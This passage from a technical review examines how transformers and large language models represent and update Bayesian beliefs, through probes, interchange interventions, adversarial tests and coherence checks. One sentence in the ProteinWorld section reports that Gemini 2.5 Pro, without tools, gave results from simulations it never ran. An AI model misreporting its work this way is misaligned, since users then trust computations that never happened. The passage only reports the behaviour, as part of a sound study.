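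*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* later reported that training a standard transformer on the random walks for six passes through the data instead of one raised its compression score to 0.65 and its success rate with very frequent detours to 85%. A transformer also trained to predict its own next hidden state reached 0.71 and 95%. But the two measures don't always rise together. Another method in the same comparison, which predicts several tokens jointly, had a compression score of only 0.32 and still succeeded on 87% of routes with detours.

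Neither metric applies directly to a noisy HMM, in which every symbol may always be possible and two pasts rarely give exactly the same belief. But one can apply the same idea by comparing forecasts after pasts whose exact beliefs are nearly equal. In the two-state example, the exact belief in state 1 is 0.625 after four As and a B, and 0.629 after twenty As and a B. The exact probabilities that the next symbol is A are 0.560 and 0.562, but the leaky rule gives 0.608 and 0.671. The comparison shows that the leaky rule still distinguishes pasts that the exact filter treats as nearly the same, even though the rule's average error is small.

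### Learning new tasks

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests how a trained model learns from new data. Its inductive-bias probe fine-tunes the model on many small artificial datasets, each with correct answers that depend only on the state. One score then measures whether the model gives the same answer to new inputs that share a state, and another measures whether it gives different answers to inputs in different states. For both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

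When a transformer predicted the moves of a walker on a line of five positions, its most probable next move was always legal. But it scored only 0.48 for treating equal states alike and 0.68 for separating different ones, while an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. On Othello, training on games did not improve a transformer's scores. The trained model scored 0.70 and 0.62, while an untrained copy fine-tuned on the same small datasets scored 0.71 and 0.84.

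Models were more likely to confuse two states if the same next moves were legal in both, as they are at the three middle positions on the line. The difference between such states resembles the part of a belief that does not affect the next-token prediction, which a transformer need not keep in its final layer at every step. The probe may then fail to recover the position, even if the network can compute it when the walker reaches the end of the line.

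In the best-known application, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none resembling Newton's law. A model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the right law every time.

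Part of this failure may come from the choice of target. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's own mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its orbit, because a heavier planet needs more force to accelerate by the same amount. A model therefore hardly needs to represent the planet's mass to predict its orbit perfectly.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found another cause in the way the coordinates entered the network. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with unrelated starting vectors, and after training, a linear probe on these vectors recovered the positions with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on continuous coordinates for a simpler problem, with one planet and a sun of fixed mass. The result depended on how much of the past the network could see:

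- With 100 past positions, probes recovered the shape of the elliptical orbit with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with about 0.9.
- With only the last two positions, probes recovered the force with about 0.999 and the shape with about 0.9.

The network with the longer context predicted better, but Liu and colleagues describe it as a curve-fitter that has not found the governing mechanism. For this problem, however, the ellipse and Newton's variables contain much the same information. Position and velocity determine the ellipse, and the ellipse, together with the planet's place on it and direction of travel, determines the velocity and the force. A network can therefore represent the state correctly in coordinates that would fail a test for Newton's variables. The choice of coordinates would matter more for new problems, such as an orbit disturbed by a second body.

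### Searching for the worst sequence

All the tests so far use inputs chosen or sampled without regard to the model's weaknesses. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) let an adversary choose the inputs. They trained 24 transformers on chess games and had each one play black against the adversary. At every turn, the adversary picks the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply, and it wins if the model then makes an illegal move. This test needs no probability threshold, unlike the compression and distinction metrics, because a single illegal move proves an error.

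The models trained on the largest datasets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games. At the lower rate, a model would make an illegal move in about one in six games of 70 replies, even without an adversary. Against a model trained on 10 million random games, the adversary induced an illegal move in 97% of games, compared with 67% for an opponent that moved at random and 52% for one that always played the move to which the model gave the lowest probability. Vafa and colleagues had used this last strategy for their harder detours, so the Othello model that handled them passed a fairly weak test.

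A model trained on 16 million human games seemed much sounder when games against the same adversary began with ten moves from the training data, making an illegal move in about 39% of them. When games began with 60 random legal moves instead, it made an illegal move in 86%. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the model had appeared sound because its tendency to play good moves kept the game in familiar positions. Many of their models also failed abruptly once a game passed 150 moves, the limit in the training data.

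An illegal move proves that the model's outputs are not right on every sequence, but it does not show what went wrong. The model may have lost track of the board, or it may have tracked the board correctly and misread it when choosing a move. If an adversary searches for illegal moves and finds none, that proves even less, because another adversary might have found one.

For an HMM, an adversary could search for observations that maximize the KL divergence from the exact forecast to the model's. This would expose the radial filter of Wen and colleagues, since one well-chosen observation at their witness can drive its posterior far from the exact one. The process practically never produces such an observation, so the failure matters only if the model is expected to receive inputs from another source.

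### Wrong rules that the tests expose, and rules that pass

The tests detect different errors, and most wrong rules can pass several of them.

| Wrong rule | A test that exposes it | A test it can pass |
|---|---|---|
| A computation that works only at the training length | Longer sequences | Exact match at every position up to that length |
| Affine rule, rare switches | Long sequences with several switches | Average error on short sequences |
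| Leaky rule, two-state example | Pasts with nearly equal exact beliefs | Average error at any length |
| Forecasts from the last few symbols only | Different pasts followed by many uninformative symbols | Longer sequences, if the process forgets quickly |
| Merging states with the same legal next moves | Distinction with longer continuations | Legality of the next move |
| Radial filter, rare switches | Observations chosen by an adversary | Average error on short and long sequences |

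All of these tests can miss an error that is rare enough. Suppose a network applies the exact filter except after one string of 40 symbols. With two possible symbols, there are about a trillion strings of that length, so random sampling would almost certainly miss the error. An adversary guided by the network's probabilities would find it only if those probabilities became inaccurate before the string was complete.

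Other differences between networks don't affect any output. These include whether a network revises its previous belief or recomputes it, whether it stores probabilities or log-odds, and how it divides a belief between states with identical futures. Longer sequences and better adversaries can't reveal these differences, because the forecasts are the same for every possible sequence.

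## Testing whether a model uses the belief it represents

Researchers can change a network's activations while it runs to detect some of the differences that never show up in normal outputs. If the network's forecasts depend on a belief it represents, replacing that belief with another should change the forecasts as Bayes' rule prescribes. A probe only reads the activations, so it cannot show whether the forecasts depend on the belief.

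### Interchange interventions

In the common-cause task, Mohammadpour and Franke shifted a belief by amounts of their own choosing. Large shifts of this kind can put a network into a state that no real input produces. An interchange intervention reduces the risk by taking the new value from another input. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define it as fixing a variable inside a system to the value it would have had on a different input. For a belief state, the procedure is as follows:

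1. Run the network on two histories, a recipient and a donor, and store the activations.
2. Find the part of the activations that carries the belief, for example by regressing them on the exact belief.
3. Replace this part of the recipient's activations with the donor's, leave the rest alone, and let the network continue.
4. Compare the new forecasts with those of a Bayesian filter after the same exchange of beliefs.

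In the two-state example, suppose the recipient has read two As and the donor two Bs. The exact probability of state 1 is 0.919 for the recipient and 0.081 for the donor, so replacing the recipient's belief with the donor's should lower its forecast of A from 0.701 to 0.299. Checking this forecast tests the readout, the step from belief to output. To test the update rule, we can let the recipient read one more symbol and check its next forecast. If that symbol is an A, the exact filter, starting from the implanted belief, gives another A a probability of 0.472, compared with 0.717 without the exchange.

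A network can pass the readout test and fail the update test. For example, a transformer might use the implanted belief for its current forecast but compute its next belief from the cached symbols alone. Its first forecast would fall to 0.299, but its forecast after the next A would still be 0.717.

The leaky rule would also give 0.472 in this example, so these histories can't distinguish it from the exact filter. With a donor that has read twenty As, the two rules give different forecasts after a B. The exact filter gives A a probability of 0.562, and the leaky rule gives it 0.671.

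The exchange also has to leave part of the state in place. If researchers replace a recurrent network's entire state, the network will behave exactly as it does after the donor's history, whether or not the state contains anything like a belief.

### A belief that the reward ignores

Li and colleagues used such tests to study what happens to part of a belief when further training no longer rewards its use. In their HMMs, the hidden state consists of a task variable and a nuisance variable, each with three values. In the main version, the two variables change independently, and each of the six tokens combines one symbol from each variable. Four-layer transformers and two-layer GRUs learned to predict the next token to within 0.0005 nats of the best possible loss.

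In the second stage of training, a special query token asked the network for an answer, and any token with the right task symbol earned the reward. Two tokens share each task symbol, so the reward was indifferent between them. The original network was not indifferent, because its preference depended on its belief about the nuisance variable. Li and colleagues then measured three properties of the nuisance belief, each relative to the network before the second stage:

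- Decodable: how well a linear probe recovers it.
- Used: how much the answer differs between "twins", two histories with the same task symbols and different nuisance symbols. Twins lead to the same belief about the task variable, so only nuisance information can make their answers differ.
- Share of variance: how much of the variance in the activations it accounts for.

Comparing twins requires no probe, but it doesn't show that the information reaches the answer through the directions a probe finds. Li and colleagues therefore also swapped only those directions between twins. In networks trained with a KL penalty (explained below), this reproduced 94% to 97% of the difference between the twins' answers. The second stage had rotated the directions by 20 to 77 degrees, so the researchers had to refit them. With the old directions, the swap reproduced only 78% to 88% of the difference, and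 the old probe failed altogether, which could easily have been mistaken for a loss of information.

### Why the share of variance shows neither

A network can still represent and use a belief that accounts for only a small share of the variance in its activations. Li and colleagues' proof about invertible changes of coordinates covers interventions as well as probes. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated activations, u and v, each with a variance of 1, and the output depends on u + v. If we divide v by 10 and have the next layer multiply it by 10, v's share of the variance falls from 50% to about 1%, but exchanging v between two histories still changes the output by the same amount.

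Trained networks behaved similarly. In 172 runs, the nuisance belief's share of variance fell below a tenth of its original value, and in 153 of these the belief stayed at least 90% as decodable as before. A small share did hinder later learning. Li and colleagues froze the networks and trained a new linear readout on a task that required the nuisance belief. In one network, a probe still recovered the belief with an R² of 0.93, but the belief's variance had dropped two-hundredfold, and the new readout learned no faster than on an untrained network.

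### Results of the second stage

The table gives the results for transformers in the main version. It shows decodability separately for the part of the nuisance belief that affects the next token's distribution and for the next-token-invisible component, which affects only the distributions of later tokens. All values are relative to the original network.

| Second stage of training | Decodable, visible part | Decodable, invisible part | Used | Share of variance |
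|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward with a strong KL penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Reward with a weak KL penalty | 0.98–1.00 | 0.85–0.92 | 0.78–0.92 | 0.13–0.18 |
| Reward without a penalty | 0.97 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.53–0.67 | 0.07–0.10 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.96–0.98 | 0.59–0.75 | 0.15–0.22 | 0.03–0.13 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, long weight decay | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| Weak KL penalty, long weight decay | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.32 |

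In supervised fine-tuning, the network learned to imitate a demonstrator that knew the task variable and chose between the two correct tokens without regard to the nuisance variable. In the main comparison, the visible part of the nuisance belief remained decodable at 0.98 of its original level, while its use fell to 0.15. This is the clearest evidence in the study that a network can represent a belief without using it. However, the network's next-token forecasts still responded to the exchange of twins at 0.56 of the original level, so whether a network "uses" a belief depends on the output in question.

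The KL penalty works differently. It subtracts β times the KL divergence from the new answer distribution to the original one, and the best policy under this objective is

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(q(a)/β)

where π₀ is the original network's distribution over answers and q(a) is the expected reward for answer a. Two tokens with the same expected reward get the same exponential factor, so the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was. If the original network gave them 0.30 and 0.10, the ratio remains 3 to 1 at every β above zero. After the twin history the original ratio might have been 1 to 3, and the new policy must reproduce that as well, which it can do only by continuing to use the nuisance belief.

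A difference in reward cannot explain the contrast between the two methods. With β = 1, the penalized networks earned an average reward of 0.691, compared with 0.693 for the fine-tuned networks, and still made full use of the nuisance belief. According to Li and colleagues, most current recipes for training language models by reinforcement learning omit the penalty.

Without the penalty, the small transformers settled largely on one token per task symbol, whatever the history. Two Qwen3 language models, given streams of six letters from the same process, instead exaggerated their original preferences ten- to twentyfold. With a penalty of at least 0.3, the language models returned to preferences close to the original. The nuisance belief remained decodable in every run. The agreement across models about the penalty's effect makes that finding more convincing, though both language models belong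 to one family.

Erasing the invisible component required much harsher training conditions. Weight decay shrinks a network's weights a little at every step, so only weights that are useful for the training objective stay large. Li and colleagues set it unusually high and trained for 50,000 steps instead of 5,000. During supervised fine-tuning, the decodability of the invisible component fell to 0.69 after 10,000 steps, 0.30 after 30,000 and 0.001 at the end, while that of the visible component was still 0.90. These long runs used only one random seed each. Because the probes are linear, a belief that survived in a non-linear form would also count as erased.

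### Recurrent networks and transformers

Li and colleagues also ran the update test. At an ordinary position in the sequence, they replaced the nuisance part of the network's state with a twin's and had the network process the tokens that followed. They measured the KL between its next-token forecasts with and without the replacement, then divided it by the KL from the same replacement in the exact filter. For GRUs before the second stage, this ratio was between 0.99 and 1.04 at every distance tested, so the implanted belief affected later forecasts about as strongly as Bayes' rule requires.

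This is some of the best evidence that a trained network revises a belief in the Bayesian way, but the ratio compares only the sizes of the changes, so a network whose forecasts moved by the right amount in the wrong direction could also score 1. Measuring the KL divergence from the filter's changed forecast to the network's would be a stricter test.

The exchanged value must also be one the process can produce. When Li and colleagues exchanged only the invisible component, they created beliefs that no history leads to, and the ratio two tokens later fell to 0.40–0.51, even in the original GRUs.

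After supervised fine-tuning, the GRUs' own updates used the invisible component at only 0.01 of the original level, although more than half of it could still be decoded from the same state. In another version of the process, the visible symbols mix the two variables, so updating the task belief requires the nuisance belief. In this version, the GRUs continued to use the nuisance belief at 0.75 to 1.13 times the original level, regardless of what the second stage rewarded.

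The update test is harder to apply to a transformer. If researchers change one layer or one position, the network can restore the old belief from the layers and positions they left alone. Li and colleagues therefore changed the residual stream at every layer and at every position up to the chosen one. Even so, the effect two tokens later was only 0.37 to 0.77 times that of the exact filter, because the activations still contained the symbols and later positions could recompute part of the original belief from them. Such a score shows that past symbols also affect the forecast without going through the represented belief, not that the transformer's update rule is wrong.

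This difference also affected what the networks lost. A GRU carries one state through the whole sequence, so the loss of a belief at the query spreads to other positions. When the nuisance variable changed slowly, GRUs trained on objectives that did not need the invisible component retained 14% to 53% of its decodability at ordinary positions, while transformers retained 79% to 95%. Similarly, when a GRU needs a belief at the query, it also preserves that belief at other positions. Under a KL penalty and long weight decay, GRUs kept the whole invisible component because their answers depended on the state carrying the full nuisance belief to the query. Transformers, which can recompute that belief from the context at the query, kept 64%.

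### Comparing whole state machines

An older method compares the whole network with the whole ideal observer. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained recurrent networks on 14 tasks in which a hidden quantity is drawn at random and stays fixed for 20 steps. In ten tasks, the network predicts the next observation, such as the next flip of a coin with unknown bias. In the other four, it chooses between two slot machines with unknown payoffs.

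If every bias is equally likely at first, the ideal observer's state for the coin is a pair of counts, one for heads and one for tails. The counts start at (1, 1), and each flip adds one to the matching count. After heads, tails, heads, the state is (3, 2) and the forecast of heads is 3/5.

The comparison borrows the concept of simulation from computer science. A machine M simulates a machine N if some map φ from the states of N to the states of M meets two conditions:

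- Transitions: if an input takes N from state s to state s′, the same input takes M from φ(s) to φ(s′).
- Outputs: in state φ(s), M gives the same output as N in state s.

If each machine simulates the other, they perform the same computation in different coordinates. In principle, one could translate a state of N into a state of M once, then run M in place of N indefinitely.

Mikulik and colleagues tested something weaker. They gave the trained network and the ideal observer the same inputs, trained a small neural network to translate states between them at each step, and measured the error on 500 new episodes. They then put each translated state into the other system and read a single output, without running it further. Translating the trained network's states into the ideal observer's is therefore essentially a non-linear probe. The reverse translation is closer to an interchange intervention,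 because it puts an ideal state into the trained network and checks the output.

The trained networks' forecasts were almost identical to the ideal ones. The ideal observer also simulated the networks well, with very small errors in states and outputs. When the networks simulated the ideal observer, the states matched fairly well, but on some tasks the outputs did not. Mikulik and colleagues suggest that the networks distinguish histories that the ideal observer merges. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads both lead the ideal observer to the state (3, 2), but may leave a network in two different states. A map from the ideal observer's states to the network's cannot send (3, 2) to both.

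The implanting procedure may also be responsible, because it set only the two to four directions in which the network's state varies most and fixed the others at their averages. These directions explained 88% to 97% of the variance after training, but Li and colleagues' results show that a network may depend heavily on directions with little variance.

On the slot-machine tasks, even untrained networks had states that translated well into the ideal ones. An untrained recurrent network usually reaches a different state after every history, so a flexible map can calculate the right counts from it. This is a non-linear version of the problem with fractals in untrained networks. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison on a slot-machine task and found the closest match, in both directions, in networks with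 extra modules trained to predict observations. Networks trained only on reward made nearly optimal choices, but their states matched the ideal ones less closely.

### Several explanations for one network

More than one computation may perfectly match a network's behavior under interventions. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that the researchers could list every candidate explanation. One network computed the exclusive-or of two bits with two hidden layers of three neurons each. Simpler operations can be combined in several ways to compute exclusive-or, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

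The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute the right answer on their own. They found 85 perfect circuits and, on average, about 536 ways to assign logical operations to the neurons of each one. They then started from two algorithms and searched for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

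When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical operations at once reduced the number but still left more than one. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) states more generally that exact agreement under interventions does not reveal where a network represents each variable of the algorithm.

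An interchange test first applies an invertible map to the activations, so that each variable of the algorithm has its own coordinates. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if this map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it, under fairly mild conditions. The main conditions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for every possible output, each layer has some activation that leads to it. An unrestricted map can then produce the match itself, by identifying the input from the activations and choosing new activations that lead to the answer the algorithm requires.

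Sutter and colleagues tested language models with random weights on a task that requires completing a sentence with the correct name out of two. The models could not do the task, but with a sufficiently complex map, interchange interventions still produced the algorithm's answer 100% of the time.

The exact posterior is a function of the symbol history, so a researcher using a flexible enough map could mistake a network that only stores the symbols for a Bayesian filter.

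### Restricted maps, new inputs and simplicity

The usual reply is to allow only linear maps or rotations, as most studies of belief states do. In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, one language model began to learn the name task after about 3,000 training steps. A complex map matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, even before training, whereas the success of linear maps roughly followed the model's progress. But the restriction assumes that networks store the relevant information linearly, and the hand-built transformer for the exclusive-or process does not store it that way.

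Another safeguard is to test the map on inputs that were not used to fit it. The complex map failed when Sutter and colleagues tested it on sentences with names it had not been fitted on. It had passed on new sentences with familiar names, so new inputs can still be too similar to the fitting inputs to reveal a failure. For a belief state, a researcher could fit the map on short histories and test it on long runs of one symbol, or fit it to the next forecast and test it on forecasts several steps later.

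Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that using linear maps and testing on new inputs is not always enough to show that a network uses a distinction. If one direction in the network separates two kinds of input but has no effect on the output, and an unrelated direction controls the output, a linear map can join the two into a single coordinate. Swapping that coordinate between inputs then changes the output as though the network used the distinction. With a slightly extended rotation, they made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the next verb was singular or plural, though no competent model of English would use gender for this.

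A more worrying case comes from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that adds two-digit numbers. Intervening on one coordinate changed the tens digit as if that coordinate held the "carry the one" step. But removing the two directions involved lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model barely needed them for addition, though not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

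The same check suits belief states. The ordinary probe that Emneby and colleagues examined there also relied on directions that hardly affected the output. If a network uses the belief along certain directions, removing them should make its forecasts worse. A further advantage of Li and colleagues' interventions is that the directions came from regression on the exact belief, not from a search for directions that made the exchange succeed. A false match is still possible, but the regression was not optimized to produce one.

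Simplicity is a weaker guide. A simple map and a simple algorithm leave less room for coincidence, but Méloux and colleagues found that more than one explanation remained even when they preferred the smallest circuit. They also discuss a pragmatic reply, which accepts several explanations as long as each can be used to predict and control the network's behaviour. That may be enough for steering a model's forecasts, but not for finding out which update rule the model follows.

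Choosing the most accurate explanation of a network can also make its errors impossible to identify. If a network multiplies its log-odds by 0.7 at every step, a leaky accumulator describes it perfectly and the Bayesian filter only approximately. The network is far too confident after twenty As and a B, but under the first description this is not a mistake, because a leaky accumulator would be equally confident. Its belief is wrong only when judged by the Bayesian filter, which fits the network less well. Geiger and colleagues point out that on many accounts a state represents something only if it can also misrepresent it, and that this may require preferring a simpler or more ideal description to a more accurate one.

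## Belief updating in large language models

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the process that produced the training data, so they could calculate the exact posterior. Nobody knows the process that produced the text a large language model trains on. Jerpelea avoided this problem by planting a hidden state in ordinary-looking text and training a new model on it. Researchers who study existing models can instead put data from a known process in the prompt and compare the model with an exact observer, or test whether the model's probabilities are coherent, meaning that they fit together as any Bayesian observer's would.

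The word "belief" covers three different measurements in this research:

- A stated belief is a probability that the model writes out, such as "70%".
- An implied belief comes from the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens.
- A decoded belief is what a probe recovers from the activations.

The probability a model states, the probability it assigns to an answer token, and the probability a probe recovers from its activations can differ for the same question. Asked whether a coin is biased, a model could write "70%" in one answer and give the token "yes" a probability of 0.95 in another, while a probe recovers 0.60.

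### Hidden Markov models in the prompt

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, gave Qwen and Llama models sequences from 234 HMMs and measured how well they predicted the next symbol. The models had not been trained on these processes and had to learn them from the prompt. As the sequences grew towards 2,048 symbols, the models' accuracy often approached that of the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most probable path of hidden states and was given the true transition and emission probabilities. In one example with eight states and eight symbols, a Qwen model did better than standard methods that estimate an HMM from the same sequence.

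These results support the claim that the outputs are right, but only for some processes. The models reliably came close to Viterbi when the symbols were fairly predictable and the influence of old hidden states faded quickly. When that influence fades quickly, a forecast from the latest symbol alone is almost as accurate as Viterbi's, so a model can do well with hardly any belief about the hidden state. Viterbi is also a slightly lower standard than the Bayesian filter, because it forecasts from one path of hidden states instead of averaging over all possible paths.

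The models did worst when states changed slowly and symbols were noisy, which is where a filter helps most. But such processes are hard to learn from a prompt. At the slowest setting tested, a symmetric two-state process would switch with probability 0.005 at each step, so 2,048 symbols would contain only about ten switches for estimating that rate. A model could apply Bayes' rule correctly to its estimates and still do worse than an observer who knew the true values.

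In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, the 2026 follow-up, Dai and colleagues looked for the computation behind these forecasts. They compared 12 models with several prediction methods on 75 HMMs, and no single method matched the models in every case. They then probed Qwen-3-1.7B, using only the highest-variance directions in its activations so that the probe could not rely on directions that barely vary. For an HMM with three states, 243 directions were enough to recover the exact belief almost perfectly. The recovered beliefs formed a noisy version of a fractal like the one in small transformers.

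The probe worked from layer 1 onward, too early for the model to have applied the Bayesian filter step by step to a long prompt. In this process, the influence of an old state shrinks by about a quarter at each step, so a record of the last 15 or so symbols would contain nearly all the information the probe needed.

Dai and colleagues then used interchange interventions, which replaced activations at the latest position with those from a second history. Replacing only the directions the probe used was enough to move the forecast towards the one the second history implied. But in a slow, noisy process, the intervention failed in layers 0 to 2, even when they replaced the whole activation vector. The belief was easy to decode in those layers, but later layers could still get the original symbols from earlier positions.

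Dai and colleagues also replaced the quantities that simpler predictors would compute. In the same slow process, replacing a forecast based on only the latest symbol had almost no effect, while replacing one based on the last four symbols had a strong effect. They conclude that the models approximate the filter with a finite window instead of performing optimal step-by-step inference. However, the four-symbol quantity consists of forecast logits, which are closer to the output than a belief about hidden states is. This may explain part of its influence.

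There is good evidence that this Qwen model represents the belief and some evidence that it uses the belief, but the evidence about its update rule suggests that the rule is not the Bayesian filter.

### The martingale test

A coherence test does not require a known posterior. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used one that applies to exchangeable data, which are data whose order carries no information, such as the outcomes of patients in a clinical trial. A Bayesian observer who treats the data as exchangeable must have forecasts with the martingale property:

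P(x(n+1) = z | x(1), …, x(n)) = P(x(n+k) = z | x(1), …, x(n)) for every k ≥ 1

Given the same data, the forecast for the next observation must equal the forecast for the one k steps ahead. Researchers can test this by simulating continuations, as Aswadi and colleagues did for the coin, and averaging the later forecasts. The model's own samples contain no new information about the world, so they should not change the forecast on average.

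If a coin has an unknown bias, and every bias is equally likely at first, the exact forecast of heads after one head is 2/3. Another head would raise it to 3/4, and a tail would lower it to 1/2. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by the current probabilities of heads and tails, is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, the same as the current forecast.

In three synthetic experiments, Falck and colleagues tested models from the Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families. The property held when the models generated short continuations, but in some settings their forecasts drifted over longer ones. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data as a Bayesian observer's would. Falck and colleagues concluded that learning from examples in the prompt is not Bayesian.

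The violations rule out a Bayesian observer who assumes that order doesn't matter, but there is little reason to expect a language model to make this assumption, since order matters in most text. An exact filter for an HMM would fail the same test. In the two-state example, after two As, the correct forecast of A is 0.70 for the next symbol and 0.66 for the one after, because the state may switch in between.

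Passing the test would not establish Bayesian updating either. Suppose a predictor multiplies its forecast of heads by 0.8 after each flip, then adds 0.2 if the flip was a head. Its forecasts never drift on average, so it passes. But starting from 0.5, it forecasts 0.48 after a head and then a tail, and 0.52 after a tail and then a head, whereas the exact observer of the coin forecasts 0.5 in both cases.

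### Coherence tests after 2024

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions in *From Drift to Coherence*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same commonsense question many times in a row, and they computed the probability of each option from its logits. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Most of the drift disappeared when the prompt already contained five answers the model had given independently. Fine-tuning the model to keep its successive forecasts consistent also reduced the drift, without making its answers less accurate.

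Kim and colleagues point out that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient. A model could also satisfy the property exactly without reasoning about the question, by giving each option a probability equal to its share of the previous answers. Kim and colleagues suggest that the stability comes from the model reading its own earlier answers.

Two other measures apply similar ideas to changes in belief. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests whether a model's initial belief predicts how that belief will change during reasoning. If models that start at 0.7 tend to end at 0.8, and those that start at 0.3 tend to end at 0.2, reasoning is entrenching the initial view. A Bayesian's updates would have no such pattern. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) correlates a model's updates with those that Bayes' rule requires. Across five model families,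 the correlation was higher for larger models and for those with better benchmark scores. But a correlation ignores the overall size of the updates, so a model that always moved half as far as it should could still get a perfect score.

### Stated posteriors and experimental decisions

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compares models' stated beliefs with exact posteriors in an artificial laboratory called ProteinWorld. Each of its five worlds has eight invented protein classes and six possible experiments. The prompt gives the starting probabilities and the exact distributions of experimental results for each class. An agent chooses an experiment, sees the result and states a probability for each class, and repeats this up to six times.

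Two Bayesian calculations serve as references. The "passive" one applies Bayes' rule to the experiments the model chose, so comparing it with the model's stated belief shows how accurate that belief is. The "active" one also selects its own experiments, always picking the one expected to be most informative.

When they had to write the probabilities immediately, without reasoning first, all five open models tested had large KL divergences from the exact posterior after a few experiments. Newer models often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability, while weaker ones did no better than guessing. The models ended up assigning the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability than the active Bayesian agent did.

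Reasoning made a large difference. With it enabled, the three models that support it came close to the exact posterior, and one of them, Gemma-4-31B, matched the active agent throughout. In a harder version of the task, the posterior has no simple formula and requires simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for simulation, but without tools it reported results from simulations it had not run. When it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation, and both the KL divergence and the performance gap fell almost to zero.

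Non-Bayesian updating therefore lowered performance, and the loss nearly vanished when the stated posteriors became accurate. However, the performance gap does not show how much of the loss came from choosing worse experiments. An agent that chose the best experiments but stated 0.60 where the evidence warranted 0.95 would still have a gap of 35 points. Comparing the active agent's probability for the true class with the passive calculation's would isolate the effect of the choice of experiments.

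Filbry and colleagues also had models play Twenty Questions about animals. They computed the reference posterior from the model's own judgement of how likely each answer was for each animal, so the game tests consistency rather than accuracy. The models became inconsistent after a few questions without reasoning, but Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for about ten questions with it.

These results measure only whether the outputs are right. In ProteinWorld, the prompt contains the starting probabilities and all the results so far, so a model can calculate each posterior from scratch instead of revising the previous one. When a model uses Python, a program outside the network calculates the posterior.

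### A normal distribution in the prompt

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) examined both the implied and decoded beliefs of Llama-3.2-1B. The prompts were lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution.

The researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 and plotted the activations, which formed a smooth curve instead of a straight line. A linear classifier could tell nine means apart with 87% accuracy in the first layer and 99% in the last, but a probe trained on two neighbouring means worked poorly on means further along the curve. The mean was therefore easy to decode locally, but no single direction encoded it over the whole range.

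This curved shape matters for interventions. Sarfati and colleagues moved last-layer activations in a straight line from those for a mean of 300 towards those for a mean of 700. By the time the forecast's mean reached 500, its spread was far too wide. When they moved the activations along the curve instead, the spread stayed close to the correct value of 100.

The curve represents the forecast more clearly than it represents a posterior. After 100 numbers with a standard deviation of 100, an exact observer's uncertainty about the mean still has a standard deviation of about 10. This raises the forecast's standard deviation only from 100 to about 100.5, so matching the forecast hardly tests whether the model represents uncertainty about the mean. The last layer feeds directly into the output, so steering there is only weak evidence that earlier computation uses a belief.

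Another experiment tested updating by abruptly changing the mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's forecast moved to the new mean quickly, but became much wider and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. Sarfati and colleagues compared this with a Bayesian observer who assumes that the distribution never changes. After 300 new numbers, this observer would still expect a mean of about 392, with a standard deviation of about 196.

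The model clearly did not follow that rule, but its updating could still be Bayesian, because an observer who allowed for sudden changes would also adapt quickly and become less certain at first. The slow recovery of the spread is harder to explain this way, since an observer who knew that a change had occurred and that the numbers were normally distributed would have nearly the right spread after about 20 new numbers. When the mean switched back and forth several times, the model adapted faster to later switches, as an observer learning that switches happen would.

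### Beliefs about stories

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary prose, where no exact posterior exists. After each sentence of a short story, they asked Llama-3.1-8B to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was. They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities, and divided by 10. The ratings rose and fell plausibly with the plot.

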